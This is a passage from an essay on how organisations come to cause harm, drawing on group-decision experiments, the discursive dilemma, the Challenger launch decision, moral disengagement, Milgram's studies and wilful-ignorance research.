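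Falk and colleagues asked each group member how likely it was that the other seven had all refused, in which case her own choice decided the mice's fate. A quarter of the members put the probability at 3.5% or less, half at 10% or less, and three quarters at 35% or less. Members who thought their choice was less likely to be decisive were more likely to kill. Most overestimated their influence, since the true probability, given how people chose, was about 0.2%.

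A simple model explains why these beliefs matter. Let the value of €10 be 1, let c be the moral cost that a member attaches to the mice's deaths, and let p be her estimate of the chance that she is pivotal. If she kills, she gets 1 − c. If she refuses, she gets 0 when everyone else also refuses and −c otherwise, which averages −(1 − p)c. Killing is at least as attractive as refusing if

1 − c ≥ −(1 − p)c, which simplifies to p × c ≤ 1

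A member who thinks her choice has a 10% chance of deciding the outcome will kill the mice for €10 unless she values their lives at more than €100.

Some people would kill even if they were deciding alone, and their presence makes everyone else less likely to be pivotal. Slightly more reluctant members then choose to kill too, which further lowers the chance that any of the remaining members is pivotal. Using their data to estimate how reluctant people were to kill, Falk and colleagues calculate that in groups of eight this would continue until almost everyone who weighs consequences chose to kill. In groups of three deciding about the same eight mice, the model has three equilibria, with 14%, 66% and 86% of members killing, so the share who kill could be low or high depending on what members expect of each other.

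About 18% of those who were certain they couldn't change the outcome turned down the money anyway, so some people did not weigh consequences in this way. Among the rest, the model suggests a wide gap between what people wanted and what their groups did. It implies that only 8.9% of all participants would have killed eight mice for €10 if they had decided alone.

### Learning that restraint is useless

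Falk and colleagues repeated the experiment with 481 new participants, who chose between €10 for themselves and €15 for a charity that supports children with cancer. In the groups of eight, a single selfish choice cancelled the whole group's donation of €120. Some groups chose simultaneously, as before. In others, members chose one after another and could see the earlier choices. After learning the results of the first round, everyone in the group conditions and most of those deciding alone unexpectedly had to choose again.

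| Condition | Took the €10, first round | Took the €10, second round |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 39.7% | almost unchanged |
| Groups choosing simultaneously | 58.3% | 70.8% |
| Groups choosing in sequence, all members | 72.1% | 86.3% |
| Groups choosing in sequence, first member only | 43.3% | 76.7% |

None of the 15 simultaneous groups made a donation in either round. Participants do not seem to have understated their influence to excuse themselves. On average, 87 uninvolved people who were paid for accurate predictions gave estimates of the chance of being pivotal that were close to the participants' estimates.

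The 72.1% in the sequential groups overstates people's willingness to do harm, because most of those who took the money did so after their group's donation was already lost. Of the 30 groups, 28 lost their donation in the first round. Across all groups, 87 people chose while the donation was still intact, and 28 of them (about 32%) destroyed it by taking the money, a slightly smaller share than among people deciding alone. The other 153 people chose after it was gone, and all but eight of them took the €10.

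The second round is more worrying for a standing body such as a licensing board. Most of the first members who had not taken the money saw a later member destroy the donation anyway, and the share of first members who took the money rose from 43.3% to 76.7%. An official who repeatedly votes against licences and always loses likewise learns that their vote does not change the outcome.

The experiments don't show whether anyone felt less responsible. A participant who takes €10 because refusing wouldn't change the outcome might feel as guilty as if she had decided alone. Falk and colleagues therefore describe the diffusion of "being pivotal", and recommend that organisations give their members individual responsibility. If they are right about the mechanism, reminding officials that they share in a decision will do less than changing the procedure so that their choices affect the outcome.

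### How scope insensitivity strengthens diffusion

Falk and colleagues kept the number of mice per person the same in both conditions. A group member was less likely to affect the outcome than someone deciding alone, but could affect eight lives instead of one. In principle, the larger number of lives could make up for the lower probability.

Write c(1) and c(8) for the moral costs of one death and eight, and p(8) for the chance of being pivotal in a group of eight. Someone deciding alone weighs the €10 against c(1), and a group member weighs it against p(8) × c(8). The group makes killing easier for her if p(8) × c(8) is less than c(1), which is to say if

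p(8) < c(1)/c(8)

The right-hand side depends on how steeply her concern rises with the number of deaths. If moral cost is n^a, for example, where a is the elasticity, then c(1)/c(8) equals 1/8^a.

| Elasticity a | How much worse eight deaths are than one | The group makes harm easier if the chance of being pivotal is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 times | 12.5% |
| 0.33 | about 2 times | about 50% |
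| 0 | no worse | 100% |

Someone who values lives in strict proportion to their number (an elasticity of 1) is more willing to kill in the group than alone only if she thinks her chance of being pivotal is less than one in eight. At an elasticity of 0.33, a chance just under one half is low enough. If the number of lives doesn't matter to her at all, any doubt about being pivotal makes her more willing to kill in the group. Based on what group members in the mouse experiment believed about their chances of being pivotal, at least half would fall below the threshold at an elasticity of 1, and more than three quarters would at 0.33.

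The elasticity of 0.33 comes from judgements about human death tolls. Nobody measured it for mice directly, but the experiment allows a rough estimate. If 46.0% of people would kill one mouse alone and 8.9% would kill eight, and if everyone's moral cost rises at the same rate, the elasticity is about 0.7 and the threshold about 23%. An official's elasticity for deaths abroad could be quite different.

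The gap between proportional and flattened concern widens as organisations and harms grow together. When a hundred people share a decision about a hundred deaths, the threshold is 1% at an elasticity of 1 and 22% at 0.33. Numbing and diffusion therefore make each other worse. The larger toll ought to keep a member of a big organisation careful despite her small influence, but it barely affects her if her concern has flattened.

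### A decision that every member rejects

In the mouse experiment, at least one member of every group chose the harm. Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), show that a group can also reach a conclusion that all its members reject. Suppose a panel of three officials may renew the fumigant licence only if the importing country needs the grain, no safer product is available, and the expected deaths are few enough to accept. Each official believes that two of these conditions are met, but each disputes a different one.

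| | The country needs the grain | No safer product is available | The deaths are few enough to accept | Should the panel renew? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Official B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Official C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All three officials on the panel would refuse to renew the licence if they voted on it directly. But if they vote honestly on each of the three conditions separately, each condition passes by two to one and the panel renews the licence.

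The same thing can happen on the full board of eight. If three officials deny the first condition, three deny the second and two deny the third, the first two conditions each pass by five to three and the third passes by six to two.

A board might have good reasons to vote on the conditions. If it voted on the licence alone, it would refuse to renew even though each condition for renewal had majority support, and a court or minister who asked for its reasons would get an incoherent answer. Large agencies often divide the questions among offices and hold no vote. The trade office certifies the need for grain, the chemists report that there is no safer product, the health office finds the risk acceptable, and the licence follows from these findings.

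Each of the three officials on the panel could have stopped the renewal alone, and so could every member of the board of eight. Official A, for example, agreed that no safer product was available, and that condition passed by a single vote. If she had voted against it, the licence would have lapsed. The officials therefore can't claim that their votes made no difference, which counts against the view that the renewal is a "responsibility void", the philosophers' term for an outcome for which nobody is responsible. They can say that stopping the renewal would have meant giving a false answer to one of the questions.

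That is a better excuse than powerlessness, but it is incomplete. An official who can see where the separate votes are heading could propose a vote on the licence as a whole, and whoever chose the procedure could have foreseen the problem. The excuse is strongest for someone in the health office who never learns what the other offices found. List and Pettit's argument also shows only that such outcomes are possible. These outcomes require a particular pattern of disagreement, and a board whose members mostly agree will reach the same decision by either method.

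### "It would have happened anyway"

In October 2016, after allegations of war crimes in Yemen, the British parliament debated a motion to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia. Boris Johnson, then the foreign secretary, replied that Britain would be "vacating a space that would rapidly be filled" by other Western countries with fewer scruples. The fumigant board could say the same about a rival exporter, and each of its members could say it about the other seven. Andrew Fastow, who went to prison for hiding losses as finance chief of the energy company Enron, thought that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it." He compared the excuse to defending a murder by saying that somebody else would have committed it.

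Thompson's objection that the excuse would clear everyone shows that the excuse is flawed, and Derek Parfit tried to explain the flaw in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined two people who shoot the same man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter changes the outcome, because the man would have died anyway. If only the effects of each act on its own count, neither shooter has harmed him or done wrong, which is absurd. Parfit concluded that an act that harms no one by itself can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

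To exclude uninvolved people, Parfit proposed limiting the set to the smallest group of people of whom it is true that, if they had all acted differently, the victim would not have been harmed. This set includes both gunmen but not a passer-by. If five of the eight people in one of Falk's groups choose to kill, the set includes those five but excludes the three who refused.

The mice were surplus animals that laboratories would normally have gassed, as the participants learned afterwards. Someone who took the €10 could therefore truthfully offer the excuse that her mice would have died even without the experiment. But she and the others who took the money could together have saved them, and by Parfit's test that is enough to make them a group that did harm.

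His test is harder to apply to a unanimous board. Any four officials could have blocked the licence by voting against it, and there are 70 different groups of four on a board of eight, so there is no single smallest group to blame. One could say that each official is implicated because she belongs to some of these groups, which fits Braham and van Hees's verdict that all eight votes are causes.

Other philosophers accept that the group acts wrongly but deny that any of its members must have done so. Frank Jackson argued in 1987 that when all the drivers on a road are going too fast, they are together doing wrong, though each may be right to keep up if slowing down alone would cause a crash. If he is right, Parfit's reply does not solve the problem of many hands, because a group can do wrong without any individual wrongdoer. But the example fits a board badly, because an official who votes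 no and is outvoted usually harms nobody, while a driver who slows down alone makes things worse.

Parfit thought that people should consider what others will do. In another of his examples, four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform, where their combined weight raises a lift. If a fifth person is ready to take one rescuer's place, that rescuer should save ten other people whom nobody else can reach. "Someone else will do it" is a good reason to leave a rescue for a more useful one. It could occasionally be a good reason to join in a harm. If the chairman offers to require masks in return for a unanimous vote, an official who is certain to be outvoted may save about five lives by voting yes.

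Johnson's argument has this second form, since he claimed that other suppliers would be less scrupulous than Britain. Whether it succeeds depends on facts such as how quickly those suppliers could deliver and on what terms. People who profit from a sale have a motive to be confident about such facts.

The excuse also requires an official to know how all her colleagues will vote. She rarely does, so she can say only that the harm will probably happen anyway. Parfit counted ignoring a small chance of affecting a great many people as a separate mistake. If an official has a 1% chance of deciding the outcome and the analysts expect 1,000 deaths, her vote against the licence prevents ten deaths on average, as many as the original forecast for the whole board.

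## The view that organisations do not notice or name the harm

On this third view, organisations do harm because of what they attend to and the words they use for it. An official who would grieve for every dead handler, and who knows that hers is the deciding vote, may still renew the fumigant licence because nothing in her papers mentions deaths. She may never learn that lives are at stake, or may read about the danger in terms that make it easy to overlook. This differs from the prominence effect, in which officials know that lives are at stake but neglect them for an aim that is easier to defend.

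### What reaches the people who decide

This view starts from an idea that Herbert Simon, a political scientist who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics, called bounded rationality. People try to choose sensibly, but they have little time, incomplete information and a limited ability to calculate, so they can't compare every option by all its consequences. Simon thought they usually look at options one after another and take the first that meets their minimum standards. He called this "satisficing", which *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019) describes as an alternative to the "maximizing" of economic theory.

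A satisficing board can carefully check everything on its list and still miss a harm that isn't on it. If its standards cover only price, yield and residues in the grain, it will approve a fumigant that meets all three, no matter how many handlers the fumigant kills. Simon argued that organisations make up for the limits of individual minds by giving each office a small part of a problem, but this division also determines what each office will not consider.

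In *Organizations* (1958), Simon and James March described how doubts are lost as information moves up an organisation. In "uncertainty absorption", someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on only the conclusion. Suppose the fumigant's analysts think ten deaths is the most likely toll, but see a one-in-ten chance that a fault in the sprayers will raise it to 1,000. The expected toll is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000, or 109. Their section head writes "about ten deaths", which leaves out the possible fault and more than nine tenths of the expected harm. A director with sixty licences to summarise shortens this to "low risk", and the board's agenda lists "no safety objection".

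Somebody has to summarise, since eight officials can't read every file, and nobody in this chain has lied. But rounding to the most likely figure tends to hide harm in particular, because the worst outcomes are often improbable and very large. The board can't recover the lost information, because it doesn't have the evidence and can only decide whether to trust the person who summarised it. March and Simon saw that this gives power to whoever does the summarising. It also means an outsider may struggle to tell an innocent summary from one that somebody wrote to keep the board ignorant.

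### Storms, volcanoes and the Olympic Games

In May 1999 a storm in India killed 278 people. On the same day a boy shot and wounded six classmates near Atlanta, and the American television networks covered the shooting and ignored the storm. The United States sent no relief. About a year earlier, when there was less competing news, the networks had covered an Indian storm that killed 250 people. Two days later the American ambassador declared a disaster, which released US aid.

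*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) examined 5,212 natural disasters outside the United States between 1968 and 2002. US television networks covered about 10% of them, and about 19% received help from the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance. Disasters in the news received help more often, but the coverage may not have been the reason, because severe disasters attract both coverage and aid. The researchers needed something that changed the coverage of a disaster without changing its severity.

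Eisensee and Strömberg used two measures of competing news. The first was whether the Olympic Games were on, since the Games fill the evening bulletins but have no plausible effect on how severe foreign floods are. The second was the length of the three leading stories in each broadcast, which run longer when something big has happened. They compared disasters while allowing for country, type of disaster, year and month.

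| Competing news | Change in the chance of television coverage | Change in the chance of US relief |
|---|---|---|
| Three leading stories 2.4 minutes longer | −4 percentage points | −3 percentage points |
| Disaster during an Olympic Games | −5 percentage points | −6 percentage points |

They estimate from these differences that coverage raises the chance of relief by about 68 percentage points for disasters that make the news only when little else is happening. Most disasters are not in this group, and some will get relief whatever the networks do while many never will, so the average effect is probably no more than 16 points. The 68-point estimate is also rough. Using the Olympics alone gives an increase of 110 points, which is impossible for a probability, though the margin of error is wide.

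To test whether officials were simply watching the same events as everyone else, Eisensee and Strömberg dropped the third of cases with the most competing news in each year. The effects were as large or larger among the rest, where it is hard to believe that a slow news day would by itself make an ambassador more generous.

The networks' coverage also depended on the type and location of the disaster. For each person a volcano kills, a drought must kill 40,000 to have the same chance of coverage. An African disaster needs about 40 times as many deaths as a similar one in Eastern Europe. *Media Coverage of Disasters* (Fetzer and Garg, 2025), a study of 135 million articles from 123 countries, found that foreign coverage rose with the number of deaths but favoured earthquakes, accidents and wildfires over floods, droughts and extreme heat.

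The study of US relief is strong evidence that attention affects who gets help, because the victims' need was the same whether or not an Olympics was on. It is weaker evidence that officials failed to notice the harm, since an ambassador in India can learn of a storm there without American television. Eisensee and Strömberg acknowledge that they can't tell how coverage affects relief. Viewers may lobby their representatives, or officials may take coverage as a sign that the public cares. Politicians may also want credit for helping victims whom voters have seen, in which case they know about the other victims and don't help them.

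### How damage became acceptable

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had burned through a joint in one of the booster rockets, past the rubber-like O-rings that should have sealed it. NASA had been finding damaged O-rings on its boosters for years.

In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) recalls that she chose the case as an example of misconduct. The official inquiry had described managers who broke safety rules to stay on schedule. In the thirteenth month of her research, she checked three of the most controversial alleged violations against NASA's procedures and found that the managers had followed the procedures. In 1985, for example, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and a manager waived it before every later flight that year. The investigators concluded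 that he had ignored a ban on flying. Vaughan found that a constraint required an extra review and a waiver was the signed record of an exception after that review.

She then reconstructed NASA's decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985 and repeatedly found the same sequence. Engineers discovered damage and treated it as a sign of danger. They analysed it, concluded that the joint would still hold, and classed the damage as an "acceptable risk". The shuttle flew and came back safely, so the next time they found damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted, even though the original design had not allowed for any erosion of the rings. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which people in an organisation come to see departures from their own standards as normal when an outsider would be alarmed by them.

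The pattern of damage made this easier. Several clean flights might follow a bad one, suggesting that a repair had worked. Some damage came from conditions that seemed unlikely to recur. When damage became frequent, engineers began to regard it as normal for the joint.

Alarming words had also lost their force. In 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned in a memo of "catastrophe" if nobody fixed the joint. At NASA, "catastrophe" was a technical term used to rank the effects of failure, and more than 700 of the shuttle's 60,000 parts were in the same category as the boosters, though investigators read the memo as a cry for help. Engineers and managers who wanted to tell each other they were worried talked about having "a bad day".

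Less of the engineers' doubt reached the higher levels of review, much as March and Simon had described. Before each flight, engineers at the lowest level argued for a day over thick packets of charts. The top review covered the boosters in two pages and ten minutes, without the contradictory data. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy", because the organisation's layers obscured how serious the problem was even when no individual was hiding anything.

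Cost also affected which problems got attention. One booster manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on the parachutes than on the joints, because a booster whose parachutes failed would sink, which was expensive, whereas "on the joints, we were just eroding O-rings."

### The eve of the launch

On 27 January forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time the next morning. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and more soot had got past the first ring on that flight than on any other. On the evening of the 27th, 34 people at three sites joined a telephone conference. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) later took testimony from the main participants.

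Boisjoly and his colleagues argued that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joint in time. Boisjoly compared it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. When someone asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Someone else pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, nevertheless recommended against launching below 53°F.

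George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch but would not go against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a flight. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, remembered him asking, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Mulloy said people had taken the words out of context.

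Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, repeated their case with a sketch and photographs of the soot. Jerry Mason, the senior executive present, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers then decided to recommend launching. Lund testified that he had not noticed the burden of proof switch. Thiokol normally had to show that the boosters were ready to fly, but that night it was trying to prove they would fail, and it could not.

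At about half past eleven Mulloy telephoned his superior in the launch chain, Arnold Aldrich, and warned him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes. He didn't mention the argument over the O-rings, which had lasted more than two hours. Mulloy said he left this out because NASA's list of launch criteria included weather in the recovery area but not the temperature of the joints, and because he thought his own level had resolved the matter.

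### Mistake or choice?

Vaughan concludes that the launch was a mistake made by people who were following the rules. The philosopher Robert Allinson (1998), in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, criticises this conclusion for excusing them. The engineers who knew the joint best had given a specific warning, and managers overrode it. He argues that "mistake" means a harmless slip, that "routine" can't describe such a meeting, and that anyone who proposes to risk lives has to show that it is safe to do so. Nobody told the astronauts about the O-rings, so they could not refuse the risk. He also cites the physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the inquiry and denied that partly eroded rings had shown a margin of safety. A new bridge with a beam cracked a third of the way through doesn't have a safety factor of three, because the beam should not have cracked at all.

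McDonald's memoir suggests that Thiokol had a financial motive. *O-rings and production pressure* (2019), which discusses the memoir, reports that NASA was Thiokol's largest customer, had delayed signing a large contract for more boosters, and was considering a second supplier. Thiokol stood to lose over a billion dollars.

Vaughan has some good evidence against the idea that managers simply put the schedule ahead of safety. NASA often delayed flights, including Challenger three times and the mission before it seven times, and the engineers who opposed this launch had earlier obtained a two-month delay. They had also written many of the analyses that classed the O-ring damage as acceptable. It is also unclear whether the engineers were unanimous. Fifteen took part in the conference, but the inquiry called only the seven who had opposed the launch to testify. Boisjoly insisted that no engineer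 had spoken in favour of launching, but acknowledged that some later said they had supported the decision. Both accounts could be true if those engineers stayed silent in the meeting.

Vaughan's explanation works better for the years before the launch than for the night before it. Until then, engineers and managers had agreed that the joint was safe enough, and nobody had to suppress a warning. That night, the people who decided heard the warning in full. Mulloy and Hardy may have believed that the second O-ring would hold, in which case they considered the danger and misjudged it. A failure to notice can't explain why Thiokol's managers reversed their engineers' recommendation when the engineers had offered no new reason to launch. Boisjoly made a similar objection after reading her draft: "You make us sound like puppets."

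NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and its crew of seven in 2003, after a piece of foam struck the wing during launch. Foam had been coming off for years, and engineers had come to accept it. In *System Effects*, Vaughan points out that NASA had moved or retired the managers it blamed for Challenger, so bad individuals can't easily explain why the pattern returned. The official board investigating Columbia reached much the same conclusion, but its agreement isn't independent support because Vaughan was on its staff. Vaughan thinks that someone could have prevented both disasters, although Allinson's phrase "cog in the machine" suggests that she regards such disasters as inevitable.

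### Mild words

Nuclear strategists preferred words that had never been alarming, whereas at NASA an alarming word became ordinary through use. Cohn (1987), in *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals*, describes a summer course on nuclear strategy and the year she then spent among the analysts who taught it. They called an attack on cities "countervalue", civilian deaths "collateral damage", and a bomb that released more of its energy as blast and less as radiation "clean".

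Carol Cohn found the analysts likeable and often witty, which made her wonder how they could talk this way. She came to think that euphemism was only part of the answer. The analysts judged which side was ahead by how many warheads each had left after an exchange, so they could follow an argument from beginning to end without mentioning a person. Their language also let them speak only from the position of those who use the weapons, never from that of the people being bombed. They treated Cohn as ignorant when she asked questions in plain English and took her seriously once she learned their language. But she could no longer express some of her own concerns in it, and she felt less afraid of nuclear war.

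Cohn believes that the language "both reflects and shapes" nuclear strategy. Her year among the analysts is better evidence that it reflects strategy than that it shapes it. People who had already accepted nuclear weapons would probably choose abstract words, and she had no comparable group who discussed the same plans plainly. Her account of how her own feelings changed is the best evidence that the words had an effect, but it comes from one person.

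The psychologist Albert Bandura included euphemism in a broader theory. He held that people normally avoid cruelty because they would condemn themselves for it, but that they can switch off this self-censure without giving up their moral standards. He called this moral disengagement and described eight mechanisms, which act on four parts of the situation.

| What the person reinterprets | Mechanisms | How the fumigant board might use them |
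|---|---|---|
| The act | Moral justification, euphemism, comparison with something worse | "We are feeding people, and the old product killed more." |
| Her own part in it | Displacing responsibility onto a superior, diffusing it among colleagues | "The minister wants this, and we all voted." |
| The effects | Ignoring, minimising or distorting them | "Those hospital figures are unreliable." |
| The victims | Dehumanising them, blaming them | "They never read the label." |

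In a 1975 experiment, Bandura, Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson tested whether the way a group is described affects how harshly people punish it. Students supervised a group and punished its bad decisions with what they believed were electric shocks. Some overheard an assistant call the group perceptive and understanding, others heard him call it an animalistic, rotten bunch, and the rest heard no description. The students gave the "rotten" group the strongest shocks and the "perceptive" group the weakest, even though the experimenters had changed only the description and not the facts of the punishment or its apparent effects.

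But several of Bandura's mechanisms work only if a person already has some idea of the harm. An official who looks for a gentler word for deaths must have thought of deaths, at least briefly. Moral disengagement can therefore explain how some people live with a harm they have chosen, as well as why others never see it.

### Distance

The sociologist Zygmunt Bauman made the strongest claims about how far organisations can hide harm. In *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989) he argued that bureaucracy had made the murder of Europe's Jews possible by separating officials from the results of their work. Each official carried out one step and judged himself by how well he did it. A railway clerk might schedule a train without thinking about where its passengers were going. In their files, officials reduced people to quantities that they could manage like any other cargo.

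Bauman gives the example of a June 1942 memo about gas vans by Willy Just, a technician in the German security police. He noted that three vans had "processed" 97,000 since December. He recommended shortening the cargo space to improve the vans' handling, and discussed how the "load" pressed towards the doors when the lights went out. The memo shows how completely technical language can leave people out, but it isn't evidence that the language kept Just ignorant, because he could hardly have explained why the load moved without knowing what it was.

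Bauman supported his argument with experiments by the psychologist Stanley Milgram. In the early 1960s Milgram recruited men from the New Haven area for what he said was a study of learning. An experimenter told each participant to give another man, the learner, a stronger electric shock after every wrong answer, from 15 volts up to 450. The learner was an actor who received no shocks. If the participant hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on. Milgram varied how close the learner was to the participant, with 40 participants in each condition.

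| Where the learner was | Continued to 450 volts | Average strongest shock |
|---|---|---|
| In another room, silent except for pounding on the wall | 65% | 405 volts |
| In another room, with audible protests | 62.5% | 368 volts |
| In the same room | 40% | 312 volts |
| In the same room, with the participant forcing his hand onto a shock plate | 30% | 268 volts |

Considerably fewer participants continued to the highest shock when they could see the victim, but hearing him made little difference. This counts against the view that a clearer report of the harm would stop it, since a man shouting that he wants to get out is already a very clear report. In another version, someone else pressed the switch while the participant did a secondary task, and 37 of 40 participants continued to the end. This version is closer to an office, where most people who contribute to a harm do not inflict it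 directly.

Milgram thought that vividness explained only part of the effect of closeness. A participant in the same room could no longer look away, but the learner could also see who was hurting him, and the two men might begin to side with each other against the experimenter. In the last condition, the participant also had to use force. The differences in the table combine all of these changes, so they can't show how much attention contributed.

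Critics have also questioned Milgram's procedures. Gina Perry, who listened to the recordings for *Behind the Shock Machine* (2012), found that the experimenter often departed from his script and pressed reluctant participants harder than Milgram reported. In Milgram's own follow-up survey, only 56% said they fully believed the learner was getting painful shocks. Perry and three colleagues reported in 2020 that participants who believed this were more likely to stop. If closeness made the shocks more convincing, belief may explain some of the difference between conditions. The effect of closeness has held up fairly well. When Nick Haslam, Steve Loughnan and Perry pooled 21 of Milgram's conditions in 2014, the distance between participant and learner still predicted obedience. Other psychologists, however, think participants continued because they shared the experimenter's goals.

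Historians have been more critical of Bauman. German forces and their helpers shot perhaps two million Jews, mostly at close range, so a large part of the killing did not require distance. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), Christopher Browning described a battalion of about 500 middle-aged reserve policemen. Before their first massacre, at Józefów in Poland, their commander offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to it. Only about a dozen stepped forward at once. The others knew what they were about to do, and the battalion shot some 1,500 people that day. Yaacov Lozowick, who studied the office from which Adolf Eichmann organised the deportations, concluded that its staff knew where the trains were going and believed in the purpose. Bauman's argument therefore fits a clerk at the edge of such a system better than the people who ran it.

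### If someone had told them plainly

On this view, the same officials would act if the organisation told them about the harm in plain words, even if their feelings, voting rules and priorities stayed the same. This does not follow from the other views. If officials fail to act because large numbers do not move them, a plain sentence about the deaths should make little difference. If they fail to act because they share the decision, each of the eight could read the sentence and still leave the matter to the other seven. If they have already weighed the deaths and accepted them, they will learn nothing new from the sentence.

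The Challenger hearings came close to testing this view. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, heard on the evening before the launch that some people at Thiokol were worried about the cold. At about five the next morning, Mulloy and his manager, Stanley Reinartz, told him that the engineers had discussed the issue thoroughly and settled it. The chairman of the Presidential Commission asked Lucas whether he would have changed his view if he had known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight. "I'm certain that it would," Lucas replied, apparently meaning that knowing this would have changed his view. The Commission also thought it highly unlikely that the top managers would have launched if they had known all the facts.

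Lucas's testimony is believable, but it isn't strong evidence, because he gave it after seven people had died, when any other answer would have been very damaging to him. He had also known there was a concern, and when he was told it had gone away, he accepted this without asking how.

Hardy's conduct is more telling because he acted before anyone knew the outcome. He thought the reasoning behind Thiokol's formal recommendation against launching was poor, but he refused to overrule it. Half an hour later the company reversed its recommendation, and he accepted that too. The engineers' evidence had not changed, and nobody at NASA had heard their protests during the break. Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and no one spoke. Hardy therefore heard the new recommendation without the engineers' doubts, and a single sentence from Boisjoly might have been enough to stop the launch.

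An agency could test the prediction by choosing half of its licences at random and opening the board's papers for those with a sentence such as "We expect this product to kill ten people next year". It could then count how often the board refused or required masks. An increase would support this view, but some officials might act only because the sentence proves that they knew, and an inquiry could one day read it. Telling half of the boards in person, with nothing in writing, would help to separate officials who had not understood the harm from those who had been able to deny knowing about it.

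## The view that the harm is known and chosen

On the fourth view, people who accept a harm usually have a fair idea of what they are accepting, and they prefer it to the alternatives. For example, an official who wants to be able to deny knowing about ten deaths must already suspect that there will be some. Such officials needn't be cruel, and they may be sorry for the victims.

Critics and defenders of such officials can both hold this view. A critic thinks the officials choose the harm and then avoid feeling it, perhaps by leaving a file unread or passing the decision to a committee. A defender thinks the officials made a reasonable trade-off, and that outsiders mistake it for indifference because they see only the deaths.

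### Choosing not to know

*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) tested whether people would avoid learning what a selfish choice costs someone else. It used a "dictator game", in which one player decides how much money both players get. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) gives the game's payoffs.

| Dictator's choice | Harmful game: dictator / receiver | Harmless game: dictator / receiver |
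|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 / $1 | $6 / $5 |
| Option B | $5 / $5 | $5 / $1 |

When dictators knew they were playing the harmful game, 74% gave up a dollar so that the receiver would get $5 instead of $1. Other dictators knew only that the two games were equally likely. They could click a button to find out which one they were in, at no cost, but 44% didn't, and 86% of those took the $6. Among those who clicked and found they were in the harmful game, 25% took the $6. At these rates, about half of all dictators in the harmful game would take the extra dollar, twice the share who did so when they knew the payoffs from the start.

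Someone who cared only about what each player received would have no reason to avoid the button, since the information was free and might change her choice. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, either to others or to themselves. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) reports the same result in a double-blind version, which suggests that fear of the experimenter's opinion isn't the main cause. *Self-image and willful ignorance in social decisions* (Grossman and van der Weele, 2017) models how avoiding the information protects a person's opinion of herself. She would learn that she is selfish if she knowingly refused to help, but if she refuses without looking, she can still believe that she would have helped had she known.

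Spiekermann suggests a kinder explanation, from his work with Arne Weiss. Some people may sincerely believe that fairness requires a sacrifice only when they are sure it will help, in which case they aren't pretending to be fair. But they still chose to stay uncertain, and Spiekermann holds that people have a duty to find out when doing so is easy and could lead to a better outcome.

The original experiment was small, but its main result has held up. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, combined 14 studies and found that 1,492 of 3,332 people (45%) stayed ignorant, although the rate ranged from 16% to 73%. Some of these people may not have paid attention. In one study Grossman and Hua review, far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to choose whether to know than when ignorance was the default. But inattention can't be the whole explanation, because people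 readily choose to know despite the same default when ignorance no longer gives them an excuse to be selfish.

### Leaving it to chance

People will also give up money to make a harm uncertain. Alongside their mouse experiment, Falk and colleagues let 110 people choose the probability that one mouse would die, from 0 to 100%. Each received that percentage of €20, so someone who chose 30% got €6. Those who chose a probability between 0 and 100% never learned whether their mouse had died.

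Ordinary weighing of money against a life can't easily explain a choice in between. Suppose a participant would need c euros to make up for the certain death of the mouse. If she chooses a probability p, she gains 20p and loses cp on average, which leaves her with

p × (20 − c)

If c is less than 20, she does best by choosing 100%, and if c is more than 20, by choosing zero. She has no reason to choose anything in between unless c is exactly 20. Yet 31.8% of participants chose a number in between. They took 42 seconds to decide on average, compared with 26 seconds for those who chose zero and 30 for those who chose 100%. They had noticed the harm and were bothered by it, since they also reported more remorse and a worse conscience than those who chose certain death.

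When participants could choose the odds that their mouse would be killed, only 30.9% saved it for certain. In a separate group, who could only save the mouse or have it killed for €20, 42.7% saved it, though the gap could be due to chance (p < 0.1). Letting people choose the odds didn't necessarily kill more mice, because 37.3% of them chose certain death, compared with 57.3% in the other group. More mice would have died overall only if the in-between choices averaged more than about a 63% chance of death.

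Falk and colleagues suspect that people who like this kind of uncertainty seek out organisations in which no one's choice is decisive. Their experiment doesn't test this, because participants chose a probability for themselves and couldn't join a group. If they are right, a licensing board might attract members who are comfortable sharing the blame.

### Letting someone else choose

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put students in Zurich into groups of four. In each group, player A could divide 20 points equally, or give nine each to himself and player B and leave one each for the two receivers. In some sessions he could instead pass the decision to B, who gained just as much from the unequal split. In some sessions a receiver could then spend a point to take up to seven points from the others.

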